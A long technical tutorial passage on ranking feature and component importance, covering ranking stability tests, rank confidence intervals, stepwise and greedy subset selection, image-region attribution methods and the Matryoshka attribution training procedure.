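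Full swaps require one forward pass per component. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads and 12 other processing blocks, so scoring them all takes 156 passes for each pair of inputs, plus two for the unaltered runs. Scoring each neuron in the blocks separately takes tens of thousands of passes.

Redundancy can also hide a head's importance. If either of two heads can transmit whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb, swapping one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero, as in the min(x1 + x2, 1) example. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of n components would require all 2ⁿ combinations, because their effects may not be additive. Swapping every pair in GPT-2 small would take 12,090 passes and would detect redundancy between two heads, but would miss it when three heads are interchangeable.

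## Checking that a ranking is stable

Importance scores are estimates, so a ranking can change when an analyst repeats the calculation. Suppose two features have true scores of 10 and 9, and both estimates are unbiased, with independent errors and a standard error of 1. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 1.41, so sorting them gives the wrong order 24% of the time. Errors are more likely with many features. If a table has one useful feature with a true score of 1.5 and 20 useless ones, all with a standard error of 1, the highest score among the useless features averages about 1.9, and the useful feature ranks first only 37% of the time.

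Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows from a bicycle rental table and, for each sample, ranked seven features of one fixed model by their average absolute SHAP values. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and the same order with month and working day swapped appeared in 29.1%.

### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What changes between runs | How to measure it |
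|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Which row receives which value | Repeat the shuffle |
| Test sample | The rows that supply the errors | Compare scores across test rows |
| Training sample | The rows the model learns from | Refit on resampled rows |
| Learner's randomness | Starting weights or random splits | Refit on the same rows with new seeds |

Only the shuffle and the test sample matter for a claim about one fixed model, but all four sources of variation matter for a claim about the learner or the data.

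### Repeats, refits and a corrected test

The software package by Burk and colleagues offers a t-test, devised by Nadeau and Bengio, for scores from repeated refits. The test works as follows:

1. Split the rows at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other.
2. Compute every feature's score on the test part, averaging over several shuffles.
3. Repeat with new splits, J times in all, and record the mean and standard deviation s of each feature's scores.
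4. Divide the mean by the corrected standard error, and compare the result with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

corrected standard error = s × √(1/J + test rows / training rows)

The ordinary standard error, s/√J, assumes that the J scores are independent, but they are not, because the training sets share most of their rows. Suppose a score averages 12 with a standard deviation of 20 over 25 splits, each with 90% of the rows for training. The ordinary standard error is 4, which gives a t value of 3.0. The corrected standard error is 7.8, which gives a t value of 1.5, well below the 2.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Even with unlimited splits, the corrected standard error would not fall below 6.7.

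Burk and colleagues cite two recommendations for the number of splits. The first, from a study of permutation importance, is 10 to 15 subsamples or bootstrap samples. The second, more recent, is 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows used for training. Their software warns users who run fewer than 10. It also offers the test for refitting importance, though they note that nobody has specifically studied how well the test works there.

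Testing many features also raises the chance of a false positive. If 12 features are all useless and the tests are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Holm's procedure limits that chance to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Burk and colleagues recommend this kind of control for confirming a finding. For exploration, they think it is often enough to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features declared important.

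These tests only show whether a score differs from zero. Two features can both pass easily while their order remains uncertain.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini compare the features directly. Their method starts from a table with one column per feature and one row per observation, such as the rise in error on each test row. For every pair of features, it runs a paired t-test in each direction and adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. With rank 1 as the most important, each feature's interval is:

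best rank = 1 + number of features that score significantly higher

worst rank = number of features − number that score significantly lower

Among seven features, one that scores significantly below two others and significantly above three has a rank interval from 3 to 4. If the tests are valid, all the intervals contain their features' true ranks at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A feature's true rank here is the one the same model and scoring method would give it with unlimited data. An analyst who needs the top k can take every feature whose interval includes rank k or better. This list contains the true top k with at least the same probability, but it may have more than k features.

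A hard test row can raise several features' scores together, and pairing cancels this shared variation when the scores are subtracted. In simulations with correlated scores, the method gave narrower intervals than an earlier one designed for independent scores. However, the intervals were still wider than necessary, since they covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%. They can also fail when a few observations have extremely large scores.

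The source of variation that the intervals describe depends on what counts as an observation. To study variation due to the training sample, Neuhof and Benjamini trained random forests on samples of 3,000 rows from the COMPAS data and computed permutation importance on the same 600 rows each time. Each forest supplied one row of the table. With 10 forests, parts of the ranking were still uncertain, even though the forests were about equally accurate. But resampled training sets overlap, and an ordinary paired t-test does not correct for this, so such intervals may be too narrow.

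Unused features also make the output less helpful. On a dataset with 118 features, 31 had a score of exactly zero, so each one's interval covered all 31 bottom places. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out such features first.

### Certifying only the top K

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) object that correcting for every pair of features wastes statistical power. Twelve features require 132 one-sided tests, most of which don't affect the top few places. Their method tests whether the feature with the highest score is truly the best, and accounts for having selected that feature using the same data. If the top two scores have equal standard errors and no other score lies above their midpoint, the p-value is the same as in an ordinary two-sided test of their difference.

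Suppose three features have scores of 10, 7 and 5, with independent errors and a standard error of 1. The test of 10 against 7 has a p-value of 0.034, and the p-value for 10 against 5 is much smaller, so the top score is significantly higher than both others at the 5% level. The test of 7 against 5 has a p-value of 0.16, so the procedure stops and certifies only first place. With Holm's correction over all six one-sided tests, the adjusted p-value for 10 against 7 is 0.085, and the interval for the top feature's rank runs from 1 to 2. The first procedure has more power, but it supports no conclusion about the lower ranks.

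A related test certifies the set of the top K features without ordering them. It requires each of the K features to beat every feature outside the set.

Some scores, such as approximate Shapley values, come from random sampling, so an analyst can keep sampling until the top K pass the stability test. But testing repeatedly and stopping at the first success certifies wrong rankings too often. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that address this. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which stops when the data are sufficiently more likely under the observed order than under the reverse. StableSHAP calculates how many more samples it needs to separate the features whose order is unclear. On census income data, StableSHAP gave more consistent top-five lists than ordinary Shapley sampling with the same amount of computation.

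The theory assumes that the scores are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Independence holds when each feature has its own random samples, but permutation scores are usually computed on the same test rows. Goldwasser and Hooker found the tests somewhat conservative in practice, which makes sense if the shared errors mostly push scores in the same direction. Errors that push two scores in opposite directions would make the tests too lenient.

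### RAMPART: dropping the weaker half

If only the top k features matter, precise scores for hundreds of weak features are a waste of computation. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, propose an algorithm called RAMPART, which works with any importance score:

1. Draw a random subset of the rows and a random subset of m features, together called a minipatch. Train a model on it and rank its m features.
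2. Repeat for many minipatches, and average each feature's rank over the minipatches that contained it.
3. Drop the half of the features with the worse average ranks.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the remaining features. The average ranks in the last round give the final ranking.

For M features, the number of rounds is ⌊log₂ M⌋ − ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 1,104 features and k = 10, this gives seven rounds, and the last one ranks about 17 features. If every round has 4,000 minipatches of 10 features, each feature appears in about 36 minipatches in the first round and about 2,350 in the last.

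Chen and colleagues call the version without steps 3 and 4 RAMP. They prove that RAMP ranks the top k correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of minipatches is of the order of (M³/m) × ln(kM/δ). With a total of the same order, RAMPART succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ/2 − δ/T, where T is the number of rounds. For δ = 0.05 and seven rounds, the guarantee rises from 95% to 96.8%. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

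- No top-k feature has the same true importance as any other feature.
- When two features share a minipatch, the more important one ranks higher with probability at least p, where p is above one half.
- The more important feature also has the better average rank when the two appear in separate minipatches.
- Correct orderings have a larger average gap in rank than incorrect ones.

The guarantee is of little use for realistic amounts of computation. For M = 500, m = 10, k = 10, p = 0.75 and δ = 0.05, the bound in the proof for RAMP comes to about 10 billion minipatches, while the experiments used about 10,000.

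The assumptions about order can also fail. A near-copy of the best feature, with no effect of its own, would rank high because it would usually appear without the original. Two features that are useful only together, like the two coin tosses, would look useless. With 500 features and 2,000 minipatches of 10 features each, a given pair shares a minipatch only 0.7 times on average in the first round, so RAMPART could easily drop both.

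Chen and colleagues simulated data with no such interactions. They used 500 features, ten of which affected the target, with coefficients in the proportions 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. They compared RAMPART with RAMP, SHAP, permutation importance and each model's built-in scores over 100 simulations per setting. RAMPART gave the most accurate top-ten rankings for both regression and classification. Its lead was largest when the effects were strong and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5, and it still led with 1,000 and 2,000 features.

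Some of that lead comes from the minipatches rather than the trimming. An ordinary linear regression on 250 rows and 1,000 features does not have unique coefficients, but a regression on 10 features does. The comparison with RAMP isolates the effect of the trimming better. In a smaller simulation with 160 features, four of them relevant, RAMPART recovered the exact order of the four more often than RAMP with a similar amount of computation.

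Chen and colleagues also ranked 1,104 genes by how well their activity predicted the response of 259 cancer cell lines to a drug that blocks the protein MEK. These are some of the ranks, where a dash means outside the top ten:

| Method | TOR4A | ETV4 | SPRY2 | WNT5A | DUSP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMPART | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | – |
| RAMP | – | 2 | 1 | – | 9 |
| Impurity | 4 | 5 | 7 | – | 8 |
| SHAP | 2 | 1 | 5 | – | 9 |
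| Permutation | 1 | 9 | 2 | – | – |

They found published links between all ten of RAMPART's genes and the drug's pathways or related cancers. Two biological processes were over-represented in RAMPART's list, including a signalling pathway that they link to the activation of MEK, and no processes were over-represented in the other lists. This is modest support, because so many genes have some published link to cancer. RAMPART's list also omits DUSP6, a well-known target of the pathway that the drug blocks. Its top gene, TOR4A, was not in RAMP's top ten, so the trimming changed the ranking considerably. Rerunning both methods on resampled cell lines would show how much of that change is noise.

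### Averaging models instead of scores

An analyst with several trained models can compute importance scores for each model and average them, or average the models' predictions and compute the scores once for the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice matters a lot for refitting importance and very little for conditional importance.

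Refitting importance is the difference between the errors of two separately trained models. Each model's error is higher than the best possible error, and the two excesses generally differ, which distorts the score. Averaging scores from many pairs of models leaves the average excess as it was. Averaging predictions reduces it, because the models' individual mistakes partly cancel. For example, if two models predict 4 and 6 and the true value is 5, each has a squared error of 1, but their average has an error of 0. For B models whose predictions have correlation ρ, Paillard and colleagues derive, up to sampling noise:

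error in the combined model's score = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B) × error in the averaged scores

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The formula does not account for any systematic error the models share, which averaging cannot remove. SAGE, the Shapley score based on average loss, benefits for the same reason, since it compares errors with different sets of features available.

Conditional importance uses one model for both errors. Write f for its prediction on the original row, f′ for its prediction after the redraw and y for the target. If the sampler is correct, f and f′ have the same distribution, so their squares have the same average. These cancel when the squared errors are expanded, leaving:

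conditional importance = 2 × average of y × (f − f′)

This is linear in the predictions, so scoring the average model gives the same expected result as averaging the individual models' scores. The same holds for permutation importance when the features are independent.

In experiments on three standard test functions with 20 features and 512 rows, combining the models made refitting scores more accurate but barely changed permutation scores. It also made the rankings from refitting importance and SAGE more consistent across different parts of the data.

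Paillard and colleagues predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, against an average of 54% for its ten members. Two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, had clear refitting scores in the combined model, but their average scores across the members were hard to tell from zero. The members had very different settings, including learning rates from 0.01 to 1, so some were probably weak, which would exaggerate the benefit of combining them. Averaging also hides how much good models can disagree, which model class reliance is designed to show.

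### Duplicate features

A ranking can also change when someone adds a redundant column, such as the same temperature in Fahrenheit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with redundancy collapse, one of its four conditions for reliable scores. As one feature becomes a copy of another, the remaining feature's score should approach the score it would have if the two were merged. Under the other three conditions, scores should change little after small changes to the input, small updates to the model or mild shifts in the data.

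Permutation importance fails redundancy collapse because shuffling one copy of a feature breaks its link to the other. In the earlier example with two identical thermometer columns, a column with weight b scores 2b², and the merged column would score 2. If the model relies equally on both copies, each scores 0.5, a quarter of the merged score, and may rank below a less important feature. Shuffling the copies as a block gives a score of 2 for every b.

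Elsewhere in the paper, Sengupta and colleagues cite permutation importance as a method that passes, arguing that the two copies receive nearly equal scores. But calculating the scores shows that they are equal only when the model gives both copies the same weight, and even then they do not match the merged score.

A ranking could pass all four conditions and still be wrong. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method that assigns the same scores to every input and every model is perfectly stable but gives the user no information.

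## Ranking features by adding or removing them one at a time

Stepwise methods add or remove one feature at a time and measure again after each step. This produces a chain of nested subsets, and the order in which features join the chain is the ranking. Unlike sorting features by a single set of scores, this ranking accounts for how much each feature adds to the ones ranked above it.

### Why the highest scores may not form the best subset

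Suppose there are three tests for an illness that half the patients have. The tests make their errors independently among ill patients, and also among healthy ones.

| Test | False positives | Missed cases | Error when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| C | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |

The best pair is B and C, the two tests that do worst alone. Their joint error is 6.0%, compared with 7.0% for A and C and 8.3% for A and B. For each pair, the best rule is to diagnose the illness if either test is positive. A pair then misses a patient only when both tests do, so the miss rates multiply. The false-positive rates nearly add up, so tests with few false positives gain most from this rule.

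*Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition* (Toussaint, 1971) gives an example in which the best subset leaves out the best single feature. The features in the example are independent within each class, so this can happen without strongly correlated features. Correlation is still a common cause, as with the twin thermometers.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that nested-subset methods rank subsets, not individual features. A feature that is highly relevant to the target may still rank low in a stepwise ranking because it is redundant.

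### Recursive elimination

Recursive elimination works backwards from the full set:

1. Train a model on the current features.
2. Compute each feature's importance.
3. Remove the least important feature.
4. Repeat until no features are left. The last one removed ranks first.

An alternative that takes less computation is to score the features once and remove them in that order. Gregorutti and colleagues compared this with recursive elimination, using random forests and permutation importance. In one of their examples, two strongly correlated features score 0.27 each and four independent features score 0.72 each. A one-time ranking therefore puts the correlated pair fifth and sixth. When recursive elimination removes one of the pair, the other's score rises to 0.98, which puts it first.

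They then ran both methods on five kinds of simulated data, 100 times each. These are the average test errors of forests restricted to the top five features:

| Simulated data | Scores recomputed | Scores computed once |
|---|---|---|
| 200 features, six of them relevant and weakly correlated | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| Three correlated blocks of 100, 100 and 50 features | 0.115 | 0.187 |
| Four correlated blocks, 10 independent features, 430 irrelevant ones | 0.207 | 0.270 |
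| 20 blocks of 40 features, with one relevant feature in each | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Six correlated groups and 50 irrelevant features | 0.681 | 0.778 |

The last row is a mean squared error, and the others are misclassification rates. For small models, recomputing gave clearly lower errors on three datasets and about the same errors on the first and fourth. These results don't support the conclusion of Gregorutti and colleagues that recomputing always gives lower errors for small models. When each method also selected the number of features to keep, their errors were similar on all five datasets, but on the second, recursive elimination needed fewer than 20 features and the one-time ranking about 60.

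The difference was much larger on satellite images. Each row held 36 values, from four spectral bands at nine neighbouring pixels, and the target was the type of ground at the central pixel. With five features, the forest misclassified 13% of pixels after recursive elimination and 48% after the one-time ranking. One of the four bands never appeared in the one-time ranking's top ten in 100 runs.

The evidence from other real data is harder to interpret. Gregorutti and colleagues report that a 2004 study by Svetnik and colleagues favoured the one-time ranking, but Xia and Yang (2023), in *A model-free feature selection technique of feature screening and random forest*, cite the same study as support for recomputing. They cannot both be right. The simulations are a better guide because they vary the correlation directly.

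Recomputing the scores after each removal means training one model per feature instead of computing the scores once. Gregorutti and colleagues suggest using a fixed order at first and recomputing only near the end, when most irrelevant features are gone and the updates matter most. RAMPART saves computation by dropping half the features in each round.

Xia and Yang first screen out most features with a fast filter, which compares each feature's distribution at different levels of the target and keeps the features whose distribution changes most. The number kept is proportional to n/log n, where n is the number of rows. With a constant of 1, that is 38 features for 200 rows. Recursive elimination then ranks the remaining features. Because the filter scores each feature separately, it would tend to discard both coin tosses in the earlier example, and no later step could restore them.

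### Backward selection for a single prediction

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, apply backward selection to individual predictions. They look for sufficient input subsets. Each is a small set of features whose values alone keep the model's output at or above a threshold τ, with average values in place of all the other features. The procedure is:

1. Start with every feature present. Mask the feature whose absence lowers the output least, and repeat until all the features are masked.
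2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features form the first sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently, and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the remaining features until they can no longer bring the output up to τ.

Step 1 continues after the output first falls below τ because the output can recover as more features are removed. In one beer review that a model rated positively for aroma, the procedure found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for the rating.

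Carter and colleagues' procedure handles redundancy well. In the min(x1 + x2, 1) example, where occlusion gives both features a score of 0, the procedure returns two sufficient subsets for τ = 1, one containing x1 and the other x2. If the output were min(x1, x2), the procedure would return a single subset containing both.

A sufficient subset found this way is "minimal" only in a weak sense. Masking any one more of its features pushes the output below τ, but masking two more might bring it back up. The subset is the smallest only among those on the path the search followed, and a different path might contain a smaller one. The procedure returns nothing if the average input already reaches τ, because then no particular feature accounts for the decision.

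### Forward selection and its cost

Forward greedy selection starts with an empty set. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the one that raises u(S), the value of the kept set, the most. Ranking N features takes N evaluations for first place, N − 1 for second and so on:

N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2

Ranking 100 features by forward selection takes 5,050 evaluations, and finding only the top ten takes 955. For an image or a prompt, an evaluation is one run of the model on a masked input. For a table, it may mean training a new model, and 5,050 training runs are too many for most learners. Backward selection takes the same number of evaluations if it tests every removal separately. Recursive elimination needs only 100 training runs, because each trained model provides scores for all the remaining features.

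Forward selection has trouble with features that are useful only together. In the coin-toss example, adding either coin to the empty set doesn't improve accuracy, so nothing guides the search towards the pair. Backward selection starts with both coins, so it can measure how removing one affects accuracy. Carter and colleagues chose backward selection for this reason.

However, Guyon and Elisseeff note that greedy searches in general can be robust against overfitting. A search that compares fewer subsets is less likely to pick one that does well by luck.

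They also describe a way to decide where a forward ranking should stop. The analyst adds shuffled copies of real features to the table and lets the search encounter them, but leaves them out of the selected set. The search stops when the following ratio gets too high:

share of the shuffled copies encountered / share of the real features selected

Suppose a table has 100 real features and 100 shuffled copies, and the search has selected 20 real features and encountered two copies. The ratio is (2/100)/(20/100) = 0.1, which suggests that at most about 10% of the selected features are irrelevant.

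### One objective for the whole ranking

A ranking defines one subset for every budget k, so its quality depends on all of them. Write S1 for the set containing the top feature, S2 for the top two, and so on up to all N features. The value of the ranking is a weighted sum:

value of a ranking = w1·u(S1) + w2·u(S2) + … + wN·u(SN)

The weights determine how much each budget matters. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) defines the ideal ranking of image regions as the one that maximises the sum with every weight equal to 1. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) weights each subset by the area of the region just added, which gives a plain average when the regions are equal in size. Methods that learn nested masks can set the weights by how they sample k, which Arora and colleagues draw uniformly at random in training.

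For a small table, an exact solution is possible. Twelve features have 479 million orders but only 4,096 subsets, and the best way to reach any subset depends only on the best ways to reach the subsets one feature smaller:

best value for S = w·u(S) + the highest best value among the subsets that leave out one feature of S

Here w is the weight for subsets of that size. Working up from single features gives the best ranking after 4,096 evaluations. With 30 features, the number of evaluations exceeds a billion, so analysts use greedy methods instead.

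### When the best subsets are not nested

Suppose y = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each has variance 1. Let x3 = y + noise, where the noise is independent of x1 and x2 and has variance 0.5. Let u(S) be R², the share of the variance in y that the best linear model explains using the features in S.

The variance of y is 2, and x1 alone accounts for half of it. The variance of x3 is 2.5 and its covariance with y is 2, so x3 alone has an R² of 2²/(2.5 × 2) = 0.80. Once x1 is known, only x2 remains to be predicted, and x3 − x1 equals x2 plus noise of variance 0.5. The best prediction of x2 has a mean squared error of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so x1 and x3 together have an R² of 1 − (1/3)/2 = 0.83. Together, x1 and x2 determine y exactly.

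Forward selection chooses x3 first, then x1 or x2, which tie. Backward elimination removes x3 first, because the other two features make it unnecessary, and so ranks it last:

| Features kept | Best possible R² | Forward: x3, x1, x2 | Backward: x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 2.80 | 2.63 | 2.50 |

No ranking can reach 2.80, because the best pair does not contain the best single feature. With equal weights, the forward ranking is better. It scores 0.30 higher than the backward ranking at size 1 and 0.17 lower at size 2, so the backward ranking becomes better once size 2 has more than 1.8 times the weight of size 1. The forward ranking is better for an analyst who can measure only one feature, and the backward ranking is better for one who can measure two. Recomputing the scores after each removal doesn't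 help, because x3 is useless while both of the other features are present.

In this example, the best subsets are not nested at any noise variance between 0 and 2. With equal weights, the forward ranking is better when the variance is below about 0.78, and the backward ranking is better above that. The lack of nesting occurs here with a linear model, although Frenay et al. (2013) describe it as a feature of nonlinear problems.

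Guyon and Elisseeff illustrate the same conflict with a classification problem in which backward elimination can find the best pair of features but discards the feature that is best on its own.

### Greedy rankings of image regions

Several recent methods rank image regions by searching directly for good subsets. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents LIMA, which usually divides an image into 49 regions of similar pixels. It scores a set of regions by a weighted sum of four terms. The largest term favours sets that preserve the model's response to the target class when the rest of the image is blank. The next largest favours sets whose removal disrupts that response. The other two, which have very small weights, favour confident predictions and regions that differ from one another.

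LIMA builds the ranking from both ends. Each round adds the best remaining region to the front, then moves the least useful of the eight lowest-valued regions to the back. Ranking 49 regions this way takes 805 evaluations, compared with 1,225 for forward selection. The number of evaluations still grows with the square of the number of regions.

Chen, Liang and colleagues tested LIMA on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the image model CLIP classified correctly. The insertion score is the average output as regions are added in ranked order, and the deletion score is the average output as they are removed, so a good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. LIMA scored 0.74 for insertion and 0.09 for deletion, while RISE, which averages over random masks, scored 0.53 and 0.16. LIMA took 8.8 seconds per image and RISE took 2.0.

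Some of this lead is expected, because LIMA tries to maximise a sum over nested subsets that is very close to the insertion score, and RISE was not designed to do so. On a measure that correlates the scores of removed regions with the resulting fall in output, the gap was only 0.33 to 0.32. On a ResNet-101 classifier, another random-mask method beat LIMA on that measure by 0.58 to 0.42. LIMA is therefore a good choice for finding a small set of regions that supports a prediction, but there is only weak evidence that its individual scores are more accurate.

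Researchers have often justified greedy search by appealing to submodularity, the property that a feature's gain never increases as the set it joins gets larger. If u is submodular and adding a feature never lowers it, a classical theorem guarantees that forward selection reaches at least 63% of the best value at every size, taking the empty set's value as zero. Gu, Zhang and colleagues show that this guarantee does not apply to the usual objective for images, which combines the output with S kept and the fall in output with S removed:

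F(S) = G(S) + G(all regions) − G(all regions except S)

The reason is a symmetry in how F changes when a region e is added to S. The change is the gain in G from adding e to S plus the gain in G from adding e to the other regions outside S, so swapping those two sets leaves it the same. Adding e first, to the empty set, therefore raises F by the same amount as adding it last, after all the others. Submodularity requires that gains never increase as S grows, so if the first and last gains are equal, all the gains in between must be equal too. The objective can be submodular only when every region contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, and in that case sorting the regions by their contributions would be enough.

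The three-feature example also violates the condition. Adding x2 to x3 raises R² by 0.03, but adding x2 to x3 and x1 raises R² by 0.17. Greedy search may still work well in such cases, as LIMA's results suggest, but it needs a different justification. Chen, Liang and colleagues now rely on experiments and do not claim that their objective is submodular.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues designed an algorithm, PhaseWin, to search with fewer model runs. Each phase evaluates all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It then sets aside regions whose gain was a small fraction of the best region's, and compares only the most promising of the rest before the next phase starts. With fixed settings, the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of regions. In their tests on classification, object detection and image captioning, PhaseWin came close to full greedy search on faithfulness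 with far fewer runs. Their proof that it stays close assumes that evidence accumulates steadily and that gains diminish across groups of related regions. Few users could verify these assumptions for a particular image.

Chen, Sun and colleagues use greedy rankings during training. If the top-ranked region lies outside the object's bounding box, the training loss penalises the model's response to that region. A second penalty applies to lower-ranked regions outside the box that add further support. In their experiments, accuracy improved and the top-ranked regions agreed better with the boxes, but the researchers do not treat that agreement as proof of what the model relies on.

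### Searching for one subset of fixed size

An analyst who knows the budget in advance does not need nested subsets. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that many uses of image explanations call for only one compact set of regions. They propose TRACE, which searches among sets of exactly k regions:

1. Draw a batch of random sets of k regions, with every region equally likely at first.
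2. Run the model on each set with the rest of the image masked.
3. Take the sets with the highest output, and make the regions that appear in them more likely in the next batch.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and return the best set seen.

An image with 64 regions has 4.4 billion sets of eight, so TRACE examines a tiny fraction of them and cannot guarantee finding the best one. Unlike forward selection, it evaluates whole sets, so it can find regions that matter only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the masks could correct hallucinated answers from two models that answer questions about images. A single mask repaired 94% of the cases for one model and 96% for the other. This is good evidence that the masks can change an answer, but weaker evidence that the model originally relied on exactly those regions, because a search over many masks can also find unusual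 inputs that happen to produce the desired output.

TRACE's set of k regions can be used to start a full ranking. The method orders the regions greedily, keeps the first few that together reach 80% of the set's value, and returns the rest to the pool for an ordinary greedy search. In one illustrated case, this raised the insertion score from 0.77 to 0.89. A ranking that starts from a set of size k still favours that size. In the three-feature example, a ranking that begins with the best pair must put x1 or x2 first, which lowers R² at size 1 from 0.80 to 0.50.

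*Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (Wojtas and Chen, 2020) applies the fixed-size approach to whole datasets. The analyst sets the size s, and two neural networks train alternately. The operator network learns the prediction task from inputs in which a mask leaves only s features visible. The selector network learns to predict the operator's loss from the mask alone. The selector's derivatives then indicate which features to add to the visible set or swap out of it. The operator trains on these improved masks and on some random ones, which help the search escape poor solutions.

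At the end, the selector's derivatives also rank the s chosen features, but not the others. In Wojtas and Chen's simulations, s was 5 and at most four of the ten features were relevant, so the chosen set had room for every relevant feature. A smaller s would make the choice harder and require training both networks again. On the three-feature example, an ideal search would return the best set of each size, which is x3 for s = 1 and the pair x1 and x2 for s = 2. No single ranking can give both sets, because a ranking that puts x3 first must include x3 in its top two.

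## Learning one ranking for every subset size

Greedy search takes too long for most neural networks. GPT-2 small has 157 components, counting its attention heads, its other processing blocks and the input. Forward selection would take 12,403 evaluations to rank them, each averaged over many inputs. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns one score per component by gradient descent. Each step adjusts the scores to lower a loss and uses a different budget k, so one training run produces a single ranking for every subset size.

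Matryoshka attribution takes its name, a reference to Russian nesting dolls, from *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022). That method trains a network to describe an item with a long list of numbers so that the beginning of the list is usable on its own, wherever one cuts it. Matryoshka attribution applies the same idea to the top of a ranking.

### The training procedure

The method needs a trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and pairs of contrasting inputs, such as "The key on the shelf" and "The keys on the shelf". It works as follows:

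1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Pick a pair of inputs and a random budget k, with every whole number from 1 to one less than the number of components equally likely.
3. Turn the scores into a mask whose values add up to k.
4. Run the network on the first input. Mix each component's value with its value on the second input, in the proportions set by the mask.
5. Compute a loss that is low when the network still prefers the answer for the first input. Here, the loss could be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".
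6. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every score in one backward pass, and adjust the scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, then sort the components by score.

The mixing in step 4 is the soft interchange intervention introduced earlier. Arora and colleagues used 500 training steps to rank whole components and 5,000 to rank the connections between them.

### The soft top-k mask

The simplest mask gives the k highest-scoring components a value of 1 and the rest 0. *Fast LapSum* (2026) explains that such a mask is harmful in training because an arbitrarily small change in a component's score can make its mask value jump. Between jumps the mask is constant, so its derivative is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust the scores.

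Arora and colleagues use a smooth replacement from Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2025), in *Differentiable Top-k*:

mask value = σ(score + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The shift c is the same for all components, and its value makes the mask add up to k. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are:

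| Budget k | Shift c | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Bisection finds the shift quickly, although no simple formula gives it. The version in *VisionSelector* (2025) would start here with a range from −12 to 12. At the midpoint, c = 0, the three values add up to 1.5, which is too high for k = 1, so the right shift must be negative. Each further test halves the range. The search is for only one number, however many components the network has.

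Every mask value rises with k, because a larger total requires a larger shift, which raises every value. Each component therefore moves steadily from replaced to kept as k grows. *TT-Sparse* (2026) derives the rate of increase. If m is a component's mask value, its share of any small increase in k is m(1 − m) divided by the sum of m(1 − m) over all components. At k = 1, the three shares are 48%, 43% and 9%, so raising k to 1.1 adds about 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01.

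The mask values have the same order as the scores at every budget. Training steps with k = 1 and k = 2 adjust the same three scores, and cutting the sorted list at different sizes gives nested subsets.

Training uses soft masks, but the final test uses hard ones, which fully keep the top k components and fully replace the rest. This mismatch shrinks if training spreads the scores out. With scores of 20, 0 and −20, for example, the soft mask at k = 1 is almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the masks, because the shift cancels it, so only the differences between scores matter.

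### How a score rises or falls

Arora and colleagues derive how much each score changes in one step of plain gradient descent:

change in score = learning rate × m(1 − m) × (effect − average effect)

The effect is the rate at which the loss falls as the component's mask value m rises, and the average weights each component by m(1 − m). Suppose the effects at k = 1 in the example are 1, 3 and 0. Their weighted average is 1.77. With a learning rate of 1, the scores change by −0.16, 0.23 and −0.07, to 1.84, 0.23 and −2.07. The first component's score falls even though keeping it helps, because keeping the second helps more and the budget is limited.

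The factor m(1 − m) is largest when m is 0.5, so each step mostly reorders components near the current cut-off. Varying k moves the cut-off up and down the ranking.

Subtracting the average makes a large difference because the derivative passes through the shift as well as through each score. When Arora and colleagues stopped it from passing through the shift, CPR, the benchmark's main measure of ranking quality, fell from 2.06 to 1.39.

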